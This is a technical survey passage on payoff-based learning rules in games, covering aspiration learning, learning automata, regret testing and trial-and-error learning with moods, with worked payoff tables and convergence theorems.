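Even very rare trembles affect how much time the players spend in each cell. Halving the tremble rate makes every move between cells half as frequent, so the players stay twice as long in each cell and the shares of time hardly change. These shares depend on how likely a single tremble is to move play from one cell to another. With the step size of 0.01, an upward tremble moves play from (B, B) to (A, A) about 9% of the time and from (A, A) to (B, B) about 3% of the time. The players therefore spend roughly three quarters of all rounds at (A, A) and nearly all the rest at (B,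 B).

So all four cells, including (B, B), are stochastically stable, because some sequence of events can lead play to each of them. The mismatched cells get only a tiny share of play. To make play concentrate on (A, A), the step size must also go to zero.

### Which games the theorem covers

Chasparis and colleagues call a game a coordination game if it has a set of desirable cells that meets three conditions:

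- Every player gets at least as much in any desirable cell as in any other cell.
- From any cell that is neither desirable nor an equilibrium, some player can raise its own payoff without lowering anyone else's.
- From any equilibrium outside the desirable set, players can leave one after another so that, at each step, those who have left and the next player in line all get less than they did at the equilibrium.

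In the stag hunt, (A, A) is the desirable cell. From (A, B), the column player can move to A and raise both payoffs to 4. The condition on equilibria holds because a player who leaves (B, B) cuts both payoffs, to 0 and 2. Both players are then unsatisfied and may move, so play can reach (A, A). The definition is not useful for the prisoner's dilemma, because only the whole table meets the first condition there.

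The theorem on efficient outcomes requires every player to do strictly better in each desirable cell than in any cell outside the desirable set. It also requires either that every player gets its highest possible payoff in every desirable cell, as in the stag hunt, or that the players' payoffs within any one cell differ by less than the smallest loss from leaving the desirable set. Trembles must also be small, and the proof allows a size of up to 1/16 in this stag hunt. Under these conditions, the share of time players spend outside the desirable cells goes to zero as first the tremble rate and then the step size go to zero.

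The order of the two limits matters because aspirations need time to recover from one tremble before the next. If the step size shrank while the tremble rate stayed fixed, trembles would accumulate faster than payoffs could correct them, and aspirations would wander almost at random. The typical size of this wandering is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the tremble rate to the step size.

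In their simulations, Chasparis and colleagues set the two equal, so the wandering was only about 0.4 times the largest tremble. In one simulation, six devices sat in a ring, and each could set up links from its two neighbours. A device earned 1 for every other device whose signal could reach it and lost 1/8 for each link it set up. The best network is a wheel in which each device has one link and earns 5 − 1/8 = 4.875. The devices eventually formed this wheel almost all the time, and their aspirations rose to 4.875. This game has payoff ties that the theorem rules out, so the simulation suggests that the result holds somewhat more widely than the proof covers.

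### Sharing a channel without an equilibrium

The definition does not require a coordination game to have a pure equilibrium, which matters for Chasparis and colleagues' second application, the common-pool game. Several devices choose how much power to transmit with, and a device's signal gets through only if it uses strictly more power than every other device. The successful device earns 1 minus the cost of its power, and the others earn a smaller reward for not interfering, minus their own power costs. If devices tie for the highest power level, no signal gets through and every device still incurs its power cost.

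Suppose there are two devices and three power levels that cost 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the reward for staying out of the way is 0.6. The payoffs are:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| **Middle** | 0.9, 0.6 | −0.1, −0.1 | 0.5, 0.8 |
| **High** | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.5 | −0.2, −0.2 |

No cell is an equilibrium. For example, at (Low, Middle) the row player would rather switch to High and get 0.8. Players who take turns best responding cycle through all six off-diagonal cells forever.

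Those six cells are the desirable set, and the game meets the theorem's conditions. Every payoff in these cells is at least 0.5, no collision pays more than 0, and the two players' payoffs in a cell never differ by more than 0.3. So aspiration learners with small steps and rare trembles get a signal through almost all the time, even though one of them could always do better by switching. They stay because each gets the payoff it is used to, and neither learns what its other actions would pay until a tremble makes it try one.

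This game is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap payoffs. Any sequence of trembles and switches that leads into one cell therefore has an equally likely mirror image that leads into the cell with the two players' roles reversed, so play spends equal time in the two cells. In a common-pool game with n players that meets the condition on payoff differences, each player gets through 1/n of the time in the limit. In a simulation with two players and four power levels, each player succeeded about half the time and collisions almost disappeared.

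The fairness result applies only over long periods. The players can change places only after a tremble, and at the simulation's tremble rate of 0.001 per player, a tremble occurs about once every 500 rounds. One device may hold the channel for thousands of rounds before the other gets its turn.

### Learning through probabilities

If a player's payoff measurements are noisy, about half of them fall below their own average, so under this rule the player keeps switching even when nobody else has changed actions. One remedy is to let payoffs change the probabilities of actions instead of triggering switches directly, so that a single bad measurement has little effect.

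Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, analysed a rule of this kind that has no aspiration level. Each player draws an action from a mixed strategy, then raises that action's probability in proportion to the payoff. Because all payoffs must be positive, choosing any action makes it more likely to be chosen again, and higher payoffs raise its probability more. With a small probability, the player trembles, choosing an action at random.

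Two papers from November 2025 add an aspiration level to this rule. An action whose payoff is at least the aspiration level gains as much probability as before. An action with a lower payoff gains much less, but never less than a small minimum, whereas under the Bush–Mosteller rule it would lose probability. The aspiration level follows past payoffs and adjusts more slowly than the probabilities do.

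Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, simulated the rule with a step size of 0.06 and a floor of 0.04. At these settings, an action's probability moves 30% of the way to 1 when the action pays 5, which satisfies the player, but only 0.24% of the way when it pays 1 and the player aspires to 4.

This difference determines which new actions a player adopts. Suppose a player trembles and tries an action whose probability was near zero. If the action pays 5, which satisfies the player, its probability rises to 30%, then to 51% if the player draws it again, then to 66%, and so on. The chance that the player draws it every time until it is nearly certain is about 4%. If the action disappoints, the corresponding probabilities are 0.24%, 0.48% and 0.72%, and the chance of such a run is practically zero.

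The main theorem covers weakly acyclic games in which a player always gets a lower payoff by moving from an equilibrium to a cell that is not one. In these games, every stochastically stable state is a pure equilibrium when the step size and the floor are small enough. Each improving move on the way to an equilibrium has a reasonable chance of taking hold, but play leaves an equilibrium only if a disappointing action takes hold, which becomes far less likely as the floor shrinks. The game with a way out from the first section meets the theorem's conditions once every payoff is raised by 1 to make it positive, so these learners would spend almost all their time at (X, X).

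The result is weaker for games outside this class. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* proves that in any game with positive payoffs, players who rarely tremble spend nearly all their time repeating one pure profile or another. In the discoordination game with 1 added to every payoff, these profiles are the four cells of the table, and players spend no time at the mixed equilibrium.

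Both papers allow limited noise in the measured payoffs, which must stay above the floor. The theorem for weakly acyclic games also requires the noise to shrink as the tolerance for what counts as being at a pure profile shrinks, so it doesn't fully cover noise of a fixed size. The advantage over earlier aspiration rules is that players don't need to coordinate periods in which everyone keeps their action fixed to measure payoffs.

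When a game has several equilibria, the theory also identifies which of them are stochastically stable. Each improving move has a resistance, equal to one divided by the payoff it brings the player who moves, and play favours equilibria reached by paths of low resistance. In a stag hunt where (A, A) pays 5 each, (B, B) pays 4 each, and a mismatch pays 1 to the player on A and 3 to the player on B, moving from a mismatch to (A, A) has resistance 1/5 and moving to (B, B) has resistance 1/4. The rule therefore favours (A, A). Chasparis shows that the 2017 rule favours (B, B) in the same game, because a player who deviates alone from (B, B) loses 3, while one who deviates alone from (A, A) loses only 2.

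The simulation results are consistent with this. With and without noise, the 2017 rule rarely produced (A, A), while the new rule's share of rounds at (A, A) approached 1 as runs got longer. The evidence is modest, with ten runs for each run length. It also doesn't show that players can escape from (B, B) in a reasonable time. At the simulation's settings, a lone tremble at (B, B) has practically no chance of leading to a lasting change in play, and the simulated players often reached (A, A) early, probably before settling anywhere else. Chasparis notes that smaller steps make play steadier but can make it too slow for engineering use.

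### Learning rules in random games

Coordination games and weakly acyclic games are special cases. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, asked how often learning settles down in games with no special structure. They generated 1,000 two-player games with 20 actions per player and normally distributed payoffs, and ran six learning rules in each game from 100 random starting points.

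One of the six rules was the Bush–Mosteller rule with a moving aspiration level. In each round the aspiration moved 20% of the way toward the latest payoff, and the learning rate was 0.5. The others included fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the record of its opponent's past actions. For five of the rules, players responded to average payoffs against the opponent's current strategy, which removed the randomness of single rounds. Runs of the aspiration rule lasted 5,000 rounds and counted as convergent if the probabilities of the main actions hardly changed during the last 1,000.

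Pangallo and colleagues tried to predict the failures from best responses alone. Two players who take turns best responding end up at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle. The predicted failure rate is the number of actions each player has in cycles, divided by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. The game with a way out has one cycle, in which each player uses H and T, and one pure equilibrium, so its predicted failure rate is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

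When Pangallo and colleagues grouped the games by their cycles and equilibria, this count explained more than 75% of the variation in failure rates between groups for each of the six rules. It predicted too many failures for the aspiration rule and for fictitious play. When they replaced each best-response payoff with 1 and every other payoff with 0, the fit became almost perfect for every rule except fictitious play. They attribute the difference to actions that are almost best responses, which can lead learners out of a cycle under the original payoffs.

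Cycles become very common as games get larger. With 30 actions per player and unrelated payoffs, 84% of random games have at least one cycle, 36% have no pure equilibrium, and the average predicted failure rate is 70%. Competition makes cycles even more common. With only 10 actions per player but a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% of games have at least one cycle.

These figures may overstate how often learning reaches equilibrium, because a run counted as convergent whenever play stopped changing, even if it was not at an equilibrium. With very small learning rates, the aspiration rule always settled with players choosing almost at random, whatever the payoffs, so Pangallo and colleagues avoided those settings. When learners failed to converge, their play was usually chaotic and didn't follow the best-response cycles. Pangallo and colleagues suspect that these cycles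 indicate a more complicated payoff structure that makes equilibrium hard to reach.

Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, found that the share of random games in which players who best respond in turn are sure to converge goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows. But Heinrich, Mungo and colleagues (2021), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, showed that a random order of moves leads to a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one, while a fixed order does so in a vanishing fraction of large games. With only two players the order can't help, because a player who has just best responded has nothing to change until the other moves.

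*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why a random order works. It proves that in almost every game with many players, no ties and at least one pure equilibrium, best-response paths lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium. Such games are weakly acyclic, and because they have no ties, their pure equilibria are strict. If their payoffs are also positive, the 2025 theorem on aspiration learning covers them. The theorem gives no bound on how long the players would take, and the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. Thirty players with two actions each have more than a billion profiles.

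## Two-player games with an unseen opponent: regret testing

The aspiration rules in the previous sections lead players to repeat pure actions, so they cannot settle at equilibrium in a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Matching pennies is the standard example. Two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins a penny from the column player if the coins match and loses one if they differ, so it is the discoordination game with payoffs of 1 and −1. In its only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half.

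*Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) gives a rule that gets close to equilibrium in every two-player game. The rule is payoff-based, so the players don't need to know that they have an opponent.

### Hats and telephone calls

Foster and Young describe a player who writes the names of the actions on tickets and keeps the tickets in hats. A hat with 100 tickets, 30 of them marked "heads", is a mixed strategy that plays heads with probability 0.3. The player owns one hat for every mixture that 100 tickets can express. It uses the same hat for a "day", which is a long block of rounds:

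1. In each round the player draws a ticket, takes that action and puts the ticket back.
2. At random moments the telephone rings. During a call the player is distracted and picks an action uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the day the player works out its average payoff when it was off the phone, and the average payoff of each action during calls.
4. If some action did better during calls than the hat did, by more than a set tolerance, the player takes a new hat at random, and every hat has some chance of being the one. Otherwise it keeps its hat for another day.

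The difference in step 4 estimates regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by taking that one action all day. Suppose the row player's hat gives heads 30% of the time and the column player's gives heads 80% of the time. The row player averages −0.24. Heads averages 0.6 during its calls, so its regret is 0.84. The column player averages 0.24 but would have earned 0.4 by always showing heads, so its regret is 0.16. Both regrets exceed a tolerance of 0.1, so both players take new hats.

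The comparison is fair only because the opponent also keeps its hat all day, which keeps its strategy fixed while the player measures. The player compares averages over the whole day, so a few unlucky rounds have little effect. At the fifty-fifty equilibrium, no action does better than any other on average, so if the days are long enough, both players usually keep their hats.

### What the theorem promises

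Foster and Young scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. An ε-equilibrium is a profile in which neither player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. They prove that, for every finite two-player game and every ε above 0, there are settings of the rule under which the players' behaviour on every sufficiently late day is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. "Behaviour" includes the random choices during calls. With ε = 0.05, on each such day there is at least a 95% chance that both players are within 0.05 of best responding.

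This is the middle of the three claims from the first section. The players do not settle, because a day of unlucky draws can make a player give up an equilibrium strategy. Neither player can see the other's payoffs, so neither knows that they had found an equilibrium.

"Suitable settings" means small tolerances, rare calls, large hats and long days. Foster and Young give explicit bounds for each. With two actions per player and ε = 0.1, the tolerance can be at most about 0.0002, and a player can make at most one call in roughly 77,000 rounds. Each hat must hold at least about 54,000 tickets, and a day must last more than 6 × 10¹⁷ rounds. These settings are sufficient for the proof, but much shorter days may work in practice.

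The settings also depend on the game, through a condition that Foster and Young themselves call somewhat mysterious. It concerns strategies that are almost as good as any other, whatever the opponent does:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0.99, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0.99 | 1, 1 |

Playing A never earns a player more than 0.01 less than the best reply would. Let d be the smallest such limit on the shortfall that any strategy of either player guarantees, here 0.01. The proof requires the tolerance to be at most d²/48, unless d is exactly 0. With a tolerance of 0.001, it therefore doesn't cover games in which d lies between 0 and about 0.22. A player in such a game may take a long time to give up a poor hat, yet not keep it long enough for the opponent to adjust. Foster and Young found no game in which this makes the rule fail, but could not prove that none exists.

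### Why two players can always get there

The theorem rests on an argument about satisficing paths, though Foster and Young did not use that term. Under the exact test, a satisfied player is one who is best responding.

If both players are unsatisfied, both may switch to any strategy, and a single step can take them to an equilibrium. It is harder when only one of them, say the row player, is unsatisfied, because the column player then has to keep its current strategy.

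If the column player's strategy is a best response to everything the row player could do, the row player switches to its own best response, and they are at an equilibrium.

Otherwise, some strategy of the row player would make the column player unsatisfied. The row player moves almost all the way to that strategy but keeps a little weight on its old one. The column player has not moved, so the old strategy is still not a best response, and neither is any mixture that includes it. Both players are now unsatisfied, and in the next step they can move to an equilibrium.

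In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads. Only the column player is unsatisfied, so it has to make the row player unsatisfied too. As in the discoordination game, it can't just switch to its best response, tails, because it would then be satisfied. Foster and Young's recipe keeps one eighth of the weight on the old strategy. If the column player shows tails with probability 7/8, it earns 0.75 when it could earn 1, and the row player earns −0.75 when it could earn 0.75. Both are then unsatisfied and free to change strategies.

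A regret tester counts as satisfied even with a small shortfall, so keeping a little weight on the old strategy may not be enough to keep the row player unsatisfied. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, proved that paths exist for two players at any tolerance, even in games with a changing state. For a single payoff table, the argument is short. Let the row player's strategy slide gradually from the old one to one that leaves the column player unsatisfied. The row player's shortfall changes linearly, so once it drops to the tolerance it stays at or below it. The column player's shortfall, once it rises above the tolerance, stays above it. If the row player becomes satisfied before the column player becomes unsatisfied, there is a stretch where both are satisfied, and every point in it is an approximate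 equilibrium. If the order is reversed, or the row player never becomes satisfied, there is a stretch where both are unsatisfied.

With three players, this argument fails at the second step. Suppose two players are unsatisfied and the third is satisfied. The first two have to make the third unsatisfied without becoming satisfied themselves, because a satisfied player has to stop moving. Keeping some weight on its old strategy no longer guarantees that a player stays unsatisfied, because the other unsatisfied player is moving too. In matching pennies, heads is a losing strategy for the row player against tails, but it becomes the best response as soon as the column player moves to heads. The straight-line argument also fails, because a player's shortfall need not change linearly when two strategies change at once.

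Foster and Young left the case of three or more players open. Yongacoglu and colleagues later proved by a different argument that paths exist for any number of players.

### What the search costs in matching pennies

Even when a path exists, the players have to find it by chance. If the row player shows heads with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the column player's is minus that. When both probabilities are near one half, the row player's shortfall is about |2q − 1| and the column player's is about |2p − 1|, so each player's satisfaction depends mainly on how close the other player is to fifty-fifty.

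With a tolerance of 0.1, both players are satisfied only if p and q both lie between about 0.45 and 0.55. A joint uniform redraw lands in that range about once in a hundred tries (0.997%). The chance is roughly the square of the tolerance, so at a tolerance of 0.01 it is about one in ten thousand.

Both players have to reach equilibrium on the same day. Suppose the row player draws p = 0.5 while the column player is at q = 0.8. The column player is now indifferent between its actions, so it is satisfied. The row player earns 0 but could earn 0.6 by always showing heads, so it takes a new hat even though it had the equilibrium strategy. Progress by one player alone is therefore lost. Since only one of them redraws on many days, the search takes longer than a hundred days. By a rough calculation, it takes about 170 on average if both measure their regret perfectly.

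Real players measure payoffs with error, and the size of the error depends on the length of the day. Suppose a day has a million rounds and calls take up 1% of them. Each action then gets about 5,000 trials, and its average payoff has a standard error of about 0.014. A player whose true shortfall is 0.09 gives up its hat on about one day in four. If both shortfalls are at most 0.04, the players keep their hats for tens of thousands of days on average, but a joint redraw produces such a pair of hats only about once in 600 tries. Finding one takes about a thousand days, or a billion rounds.

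Making the day longer does not change how many days the search takes, but it makes the chance of leaving a good profile by mistake fall exponentially. The players can therefore make their stays as long as they like compared with their searches, which keeps play near equilibrium most of the time. The drawback is that every failed draw takes a whole day.

Foster and Young also allow a player to use what the calls have shown, switching with high probability to the action that did best and drawing a random hat only occasionally. In matching pennies this slows the search. The best action is always pure and the equilibrium is mixed, so only random draws can succeed. If each player draws at random one time in ten, both do so in only 1% of joint redraws, and the search needs about a hundred times as many redraws as it would if both always drew at random.

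Outside advice may help regret-based learners more. In *Using Adaptive Consultation of Experts to Improve Convergence Rates in Multiagent Learning*, Hines and Larson (2008) let such learners take strategy suggestions from "experts", and they learn quickly if the advice is good.

The cost rises steeply with the size of the game. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, estimate the number of blocks needed by a search of this kind as roughly the tolerance raised to the power −d, where d now stands for the number of probabilities it takes to describe a profile. In matching pennies that number is 2. For ten players with two actions each it is 10, and at a tolerance of 0.1 the estimate is ten billion blocks. (Whether any rule with so little information could be much faster is a question for the section on memory and information.)

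### More than two players

If players can see each other's actions, they don't need a path. In a procedure that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe, every player draws a mixed strategy at random and plays it for a block of rounds, then signals by playing action 1 if its regret was within the tolerance and action 2 if not. If everyone plays action 1, they all keep their strategies permanently. Otherwise everyone redraws, including the players who were satisfied. This works in every finite game with any number of players, and play stops changing with probability 1. It could stop at strategies that are not an approximate equilibrium, but that is very unlikely. With payoffs between 0 and 1, blocks of 2,000 rounds and a tolerance of 0.1, the probability that two players with two actions each stop outside the 0.2-equilibria is below one in a trillion.

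Players who see only their own payoffs can't signal in this way, so a satisfied player can't tell when another player is dissatisfied. For this case, Germano and Lugosi (2007), in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, changed the rule so that a player whose regret is within the tolerance still redraws with a small probability. They call the modified rule experimental regret testing.

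When opponents are unseen, players still estimate regret from rounds in which they try each action at random. They all need to use the same settings and start their blocks at the same time, which is a form of coordination even though they don't observe one another.

The result holds for any number of players, but only for generic games. The definition rests on the idea of a regular equilibrium. The equations that define such an equilibrium can be inverted there, so it is isolated from other equilibria and shifts smoothly if the payoffs change a little. A game is generic if all equilibria are regular in three kinds of game:

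- the game itself
- every smaller game that results from deleting some of the actions
- the games that remain for the other players when some players' mixed strategies are fixed, for almost every choice of those strategies.

The definition excludes games with certain ties. If two of a player's actions always give the same payoff, the player can mix them in any proportion, and the equilibria form a continuum. The table with A and B is also excluded if 0.99 becomes 1, because (B, B) is then an equilibrium in which each player is indifferent between its two actions. Matching pennies is generic even though the row player is indifferent when the column player's strategy is fixed at exactly fifty-fifty, because "almost every" allows for such rare exceptions.

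Almost every game is generic, in the sense that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range give a generic game with probability 1. This gives less assurance about games that people design, which often have equal payoffs on purpose.

The step that fails with three players works if the game is generic. Suppose some players are satisfied, but their strategies are not part of any approximate equilibrium. Germano and Lugosi prove that in a generic game, there is at least a fixed positive probability that new random draws by the other players will leave those players unsatisfied and make at least one of the satisfied players unsatisfied too. With N players, at most N − 1 such steps make everyone unsatisfied, and then a joint redraw can land near an equilibrium. Without genericity, the satisfied players might stay satisfied after almost any draw by the others.

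The resulting theorem is of the same kind as Foster and Young's. For every sufficiently small ε, some settings ensure that, after enough blocks, the players are outside the ε-equilibria with probability at most ε. How many blocks are enough depends on how often satisfied players redraw. If they redraw once in a thousand blocks and ε is 0.1, the guarantee starts after about three million blocks for two players and three billion for three.

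Over time the players visit different equilibria, so the long-run record of play is close to an average of equilibria, which need not itself be an equilibrium. If they sometimes stay at (A, A) and sometimes at (B, B), the record is a mixture of the two cells.

### From most of the time to always

With fixed settings, the players always leave equilibrium eventually. They converge only if the settings tighten as play goes on, a process called annealing in both papers.

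In Foster and Young's version the rule passes through stages, each with a smaller tolerance, larger hats, rarer calls and longer days. The daily chance of moving to the next stage is so small that the players almost certainly have time to find an approximate equilibrium in the current one first. The mixed strategies then converge *in probability* to the set of Nash equilibria, which means that the chance of being more than any given distance away from it shrinks to zero. This holds for all two-player games with the given numbers of actions, now including those with a small positive d, because the tolerance eventually becomes small enough for each of them. The rule is still simple to run, since a player with m actions keeps track of 2m + 3 numbers (7 in matching pennies), though all players have to know which stage they are in.

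Convergence in probability still allows the players to move far from equilibrium infinitely often, as long as this becomes rarer over time. Germano and Lugosi wanted to rule that out. Restarting the search from scratch at every change of settings would cause infinitely many spells far from equilibrium, so they also "localise" the search. After a change of settings, a player that redraws chooses only from a small neighbourhood of the strategy it held just before the change. If it experiences a large regret, it goes back to searching all its strategies.

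They also require the error levels of successive regimes to have a finite sum, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. The probability that a regime ends outside its approximate equilibria is at most its error level, so these probabilities also have a finite sum, and only finitely many regimes end that way. Localising then keeps the players close to where they were when the regime changes.

The theorem is that in every generic game with finitely many players, the mixed strategies converge with probability 1 to a single Nash equilibrium. If there are several, chance decides which one. The sequence of settings doesn't depend on the game, so the players can choose it without knowing anything about each other's payoffs. This is a slightly weaker form of the first of the three claims in the first section, since the players get ever closer to an equilibrium but may never be exactly at it.

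For games that are not generic, Germano and Lugosi have each player add a small random number, chosen once for each cell of the table, to its own payoffs, and then play as if the altered payoffs were the real ones. The altered game is generic with probability 1, and if no payoff changes by more than ε, its equilibria are 2ε-equilibria of the original. They expect that shrinking the noise along with the other settings would give exact convergence in all games, but they did not work out the proof. They also say that their results carry over to players who see only their own payoffs. It is hard to see how this works for the noise, because a player who can't observe the others' actions doesn't know which cell it is in, or therefore which random number to add.

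## Trial-and-error learning with benchmark payoffs and moods

A regret tester spends a whole day on each strategy because it has to judge a mixed strategy by its average payoff. Players can search much faster in a game with a pure equilibrium. If nobody randomises and payoffs are not noisy, a single round shows what an action earns against the others' current actions. The rules in this section use this fact. Each player remembers an action and the payoff it expects from that action, called its benchmark action and benchmark payoff, and compares every new payoff with the benchmark.

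### Simple experimentation and its limits

Marden and colleagues call the benchmark rule in the first section simple experimentation, because a player changes its action only after an experiment yields a payoff above its benchmark. If a player's payoff changes when it did not experiment, another player must have played a different action, and the first player takes the new payoff as its benchmark. For example, if its payoff drops from 3 to 2, its benchmark becomes 2.

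This does no harm in weakly acyclic games. Outside equilibrium, one experiment by the right player moves play a step along an improving path. At an equilibrium, a lone experimenter gains nothing and goes back, and the others' benchmark payoffs return to their old values a round later. Play can leave the equilibrium only if two experiments occur in the same round or in successive rounds. If each player experiments with probability ε, a step toward equilibrium has probability of order ε and a departure from it has probability of order ε², so when ε is small, play is at equilibrium most of the time.

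Marden and colleagues adapt the rule to two other settings. If all players always receive the same payoff, each can use the highest payoff it has ever received as its benchmark. Once they reach the best profile, their benchmark actions never change. If payoffs are noisy, players keep the same benchmark actions through a long exploration phase while occasionally trying others. They then compare the average payoffs of the actions they tried and switch only to an action that did better by a set tolerance. These experiments must be rare because each one disturbs the other players' measurements. Suppose payoffs span a range of 1, unequal payoffs differ by more than 0.1, and the tolerance is 0.05. For ten players to be at equilibrium 95% of the time, the theorem requires each to experiment less than about once in 800 rounds.

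Outside weakly acyclic games, simple experimentation can fail completely. Young (2016), in *Strategic Learning*, uses a game with these payoffs:

| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **T** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **X** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

This game resembles the game with a way out from the first section, except that it has no way out. The top-left cells form a cycle of improving moves, and (X, X) is the only pure equilibrium. H and T always give a player at least 1, and X gives at most 1, so a player whose benchmark action is H or T never adopts X.

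Players who start at (X, X) eventually leave it for good. If the row player tries H, the column player's payoff falls to 0, which becomes its benchmark. If the column player happens to try H in the next round, while the row player is back on X, the column player gets 1, adopts H and never goes back to X.

### Four moods

Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, distinguishes two kinds of error. A player makes an active error when it tries an action that turns out no better than its current one. It makes a passive error when it keeps playing an action that has become worse because another player changed actions. After a passive error, a player using simple experimentation only lowers its benchmark, whereas a player following Young's rule starts searching.

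The player has one of four moods: content, watchful, hopeful or discontent. It needs to remember only its mood, its benchmark action and its benchmark payoff. The table gives every transition.

| Mood | Action played | Payoff below benchmark | Payoff equal to benchmark | Payoff above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, not experimenting | Benchmark | Watchful | Content | Hopeful |
| Content, experimenting | Another action at random | Content, old benchmarks | Content, old benchmarks | Content, new action and payoff become the benchmarks |
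| Watchful | Benchmark | Discontent | Content | Hopeful |
| Hopeful | Benchmark | Watchful | Content | Content, new payoff becomes the benchmark |
| Discontent | Any action at random | Content or discontent, by chance | Content or discontent, by chance | Content or discontent, by chance |

A content player experiments with a small probability ε in every round, however well it is doing. Watchful and hopeful players never experiment. They wait one round to see whether the change lasts, so that somebody else's brief experiment doesn't upset them. (Young notes that the wait could be any fixed number of rounds.)

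A discontent player tries random actions until it settles, then adopts its latest action and payoff as its new benchmarks. The probability of settling may depend on its latest payoff and its old benchmark, but must be bounded away from 0 and 1. So a discontent player may settle for a lower payoff than it had before, or keep searching even when its old payoff returns.

Trial-and-error learning is a form of win-stay, lose-shift in which the benchmark payoff serves as the aspiration level. A player with a win can still change actions, but only to one with a higher payoff, and a loss has to last two rounds before the player shifts.

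### One disturbance, round by round

Suppose both players are content at (H, H) in Young's game, with benchmark payoffs of 3 and 2. The column player would do better with T, and in round 1 it happens to try T.

| Round | Play | Payoffs | Row player's mood afterwards | Column player's mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (H, T) | 2, 3 | Watchful | Content, with benchmarks T and 3 |
| 2 | (H, T) | 2, 3 | Discontent | Content |
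| 3 | (X, T) | 0, 1 | Discontent | Watchful |
| 4 | (X, T) | 0, 1 | Discontent | Discontent |
| 5 | (X, X) | 1, 1 | Content | Content |

The row player reaches X by searching at random, though neither player would have chosen X to improve its payoff. The row player's search makes the column player discontent, so the column player starts searching too. Once both are discontent, they can land on any cell and settle there.

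Only the first step requires an experiment. The other steps depend on random draws whose probabilities barely change as ε shrinks. If a discontent player settles with probability one half in each round, about one disturbance in six ends at (X, X). The others end with both players content in some other cell, where a new experiment can restart the process.

The players need two experiments to leave (X, X). If the row player tries H, it gets 1, which is no better than its benchmark. The column player gets 0 and becomes watchful, but when the row player returns to X, the column player gets 1 again and is content. The column player becomes discontent only if the row player experiments again in the next round. The players can also leave if both experiment at once, because both then get more than 1.

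### Equilibrium most of the time

Young proves that if a game has at least one pure equilibrium and meets a condition called interdependence, players who experiment rarely enough are at a pure equilibrium most of the time. The payoffs do not need the special structure that weakly acyclic games have. Only the equilibrium states are stochastically stable, in the sense introduced for coordination games.

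The theorem doesn't guarantee that play settles, because content players keep experimenting and eventually two experiments come close enough together to dislodge them. Payoff-based rules with finite memory cannot guarantee convergence in every kind of game, for reasons given in the section on memory and information.

Young states that play is at equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time, but this is slightly too high if ε is also the experimentation rate. With two players, experiments alone move play away from the equilibrium in a fraction of nearly 2ε of the rounds. The safe reading is that play can be at equilibrium for any share of the time below 100% if ε is small enough.

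How small the experimentation rate has to be depends on the game. In the three-by-three game, with a rate of 1%, the players leave (X, X) about once in 3,400 rounds and need about 1,100 rounds to find it again. By this rough calculation, they are at equilibrium about three quarters of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, they stay about a hundred times as long and take about ten times as long to return, which raises the share to about 97%.

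Searches take much longer with more players. If everyone is discontent, twenty players with two actions each draw a particular profile about once in a million rounds, and they also have to settle there. Arieli and Young (2016) note in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that rules of this kind are very slow except in special cases because they repeatedly search the whole space of strategies.

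### Interdependence

The proof relies on discontent spreading between players, which requires that they can affect one another's payoffs. A game is interdependent if, from every action profile, any group that leaves out at least one player can change the payoff of someone outside it by changing its own actions.

A game without payoff ties always meets this condition, and many games with ties do too. Pradelski and Young give the example of road traffic. One driver's change of route leaves most other drivers unaffected, but a driver can always slow down a particular other driver by choosing a road that driver is using.

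If a discontent group can lower an outsider's payoff, it can make that player discontent by doing so for two rounds. If it can only raise the payoff, the process takes four rounds. The outsider becomes hopeful, then content with a higher benchmark. When the group returns to its earlier actions, the old payoff is below the new benchmark, and the outsider becomes watchful and then discontent.

Young also gives a three-player game that is not interdependent. The third player always gets the same payoff, and its action determines which of two tables the others play. One table has only a cycle, and the other contains the game's only pure equilibrium. For example, the tables could be the discoordination game and the table with U and D from the first section.

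Suppose the third player starts content and its benchmark action selects the discoordination game. Its experiments never raise its payoff, so it always returns to that action, and the others cannot make it watchful. The other two players keep searching a payoff table that has no pure equilibrium. They could reach the equilibrium cell of the other table only in the occasional rounds when the third player experiments. If the third player had started with the other action, they would have found the equilibrium.

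With two players, Young's theorem holds even without interdependence. It also extends to players who react only to payoff changes above a threshold, if players in the game can affect one another's payoffs by more than that threshold. Mixed equilibria are harder to handle because players would have to average payoffs over many rounds, and a player's mixed strategy can remove the other's influence by making the first player's payoff the same whatever the other does.

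### Choosing among equilibria

When a game has several pure equilibria, Young's theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach, and some may be much worse than others. Marden and colleagues suggested changing the payoffs in congestion games, for example by charging tolls, so that the outcome a planner wants is an equilibrium. But worse equilibria can remain.

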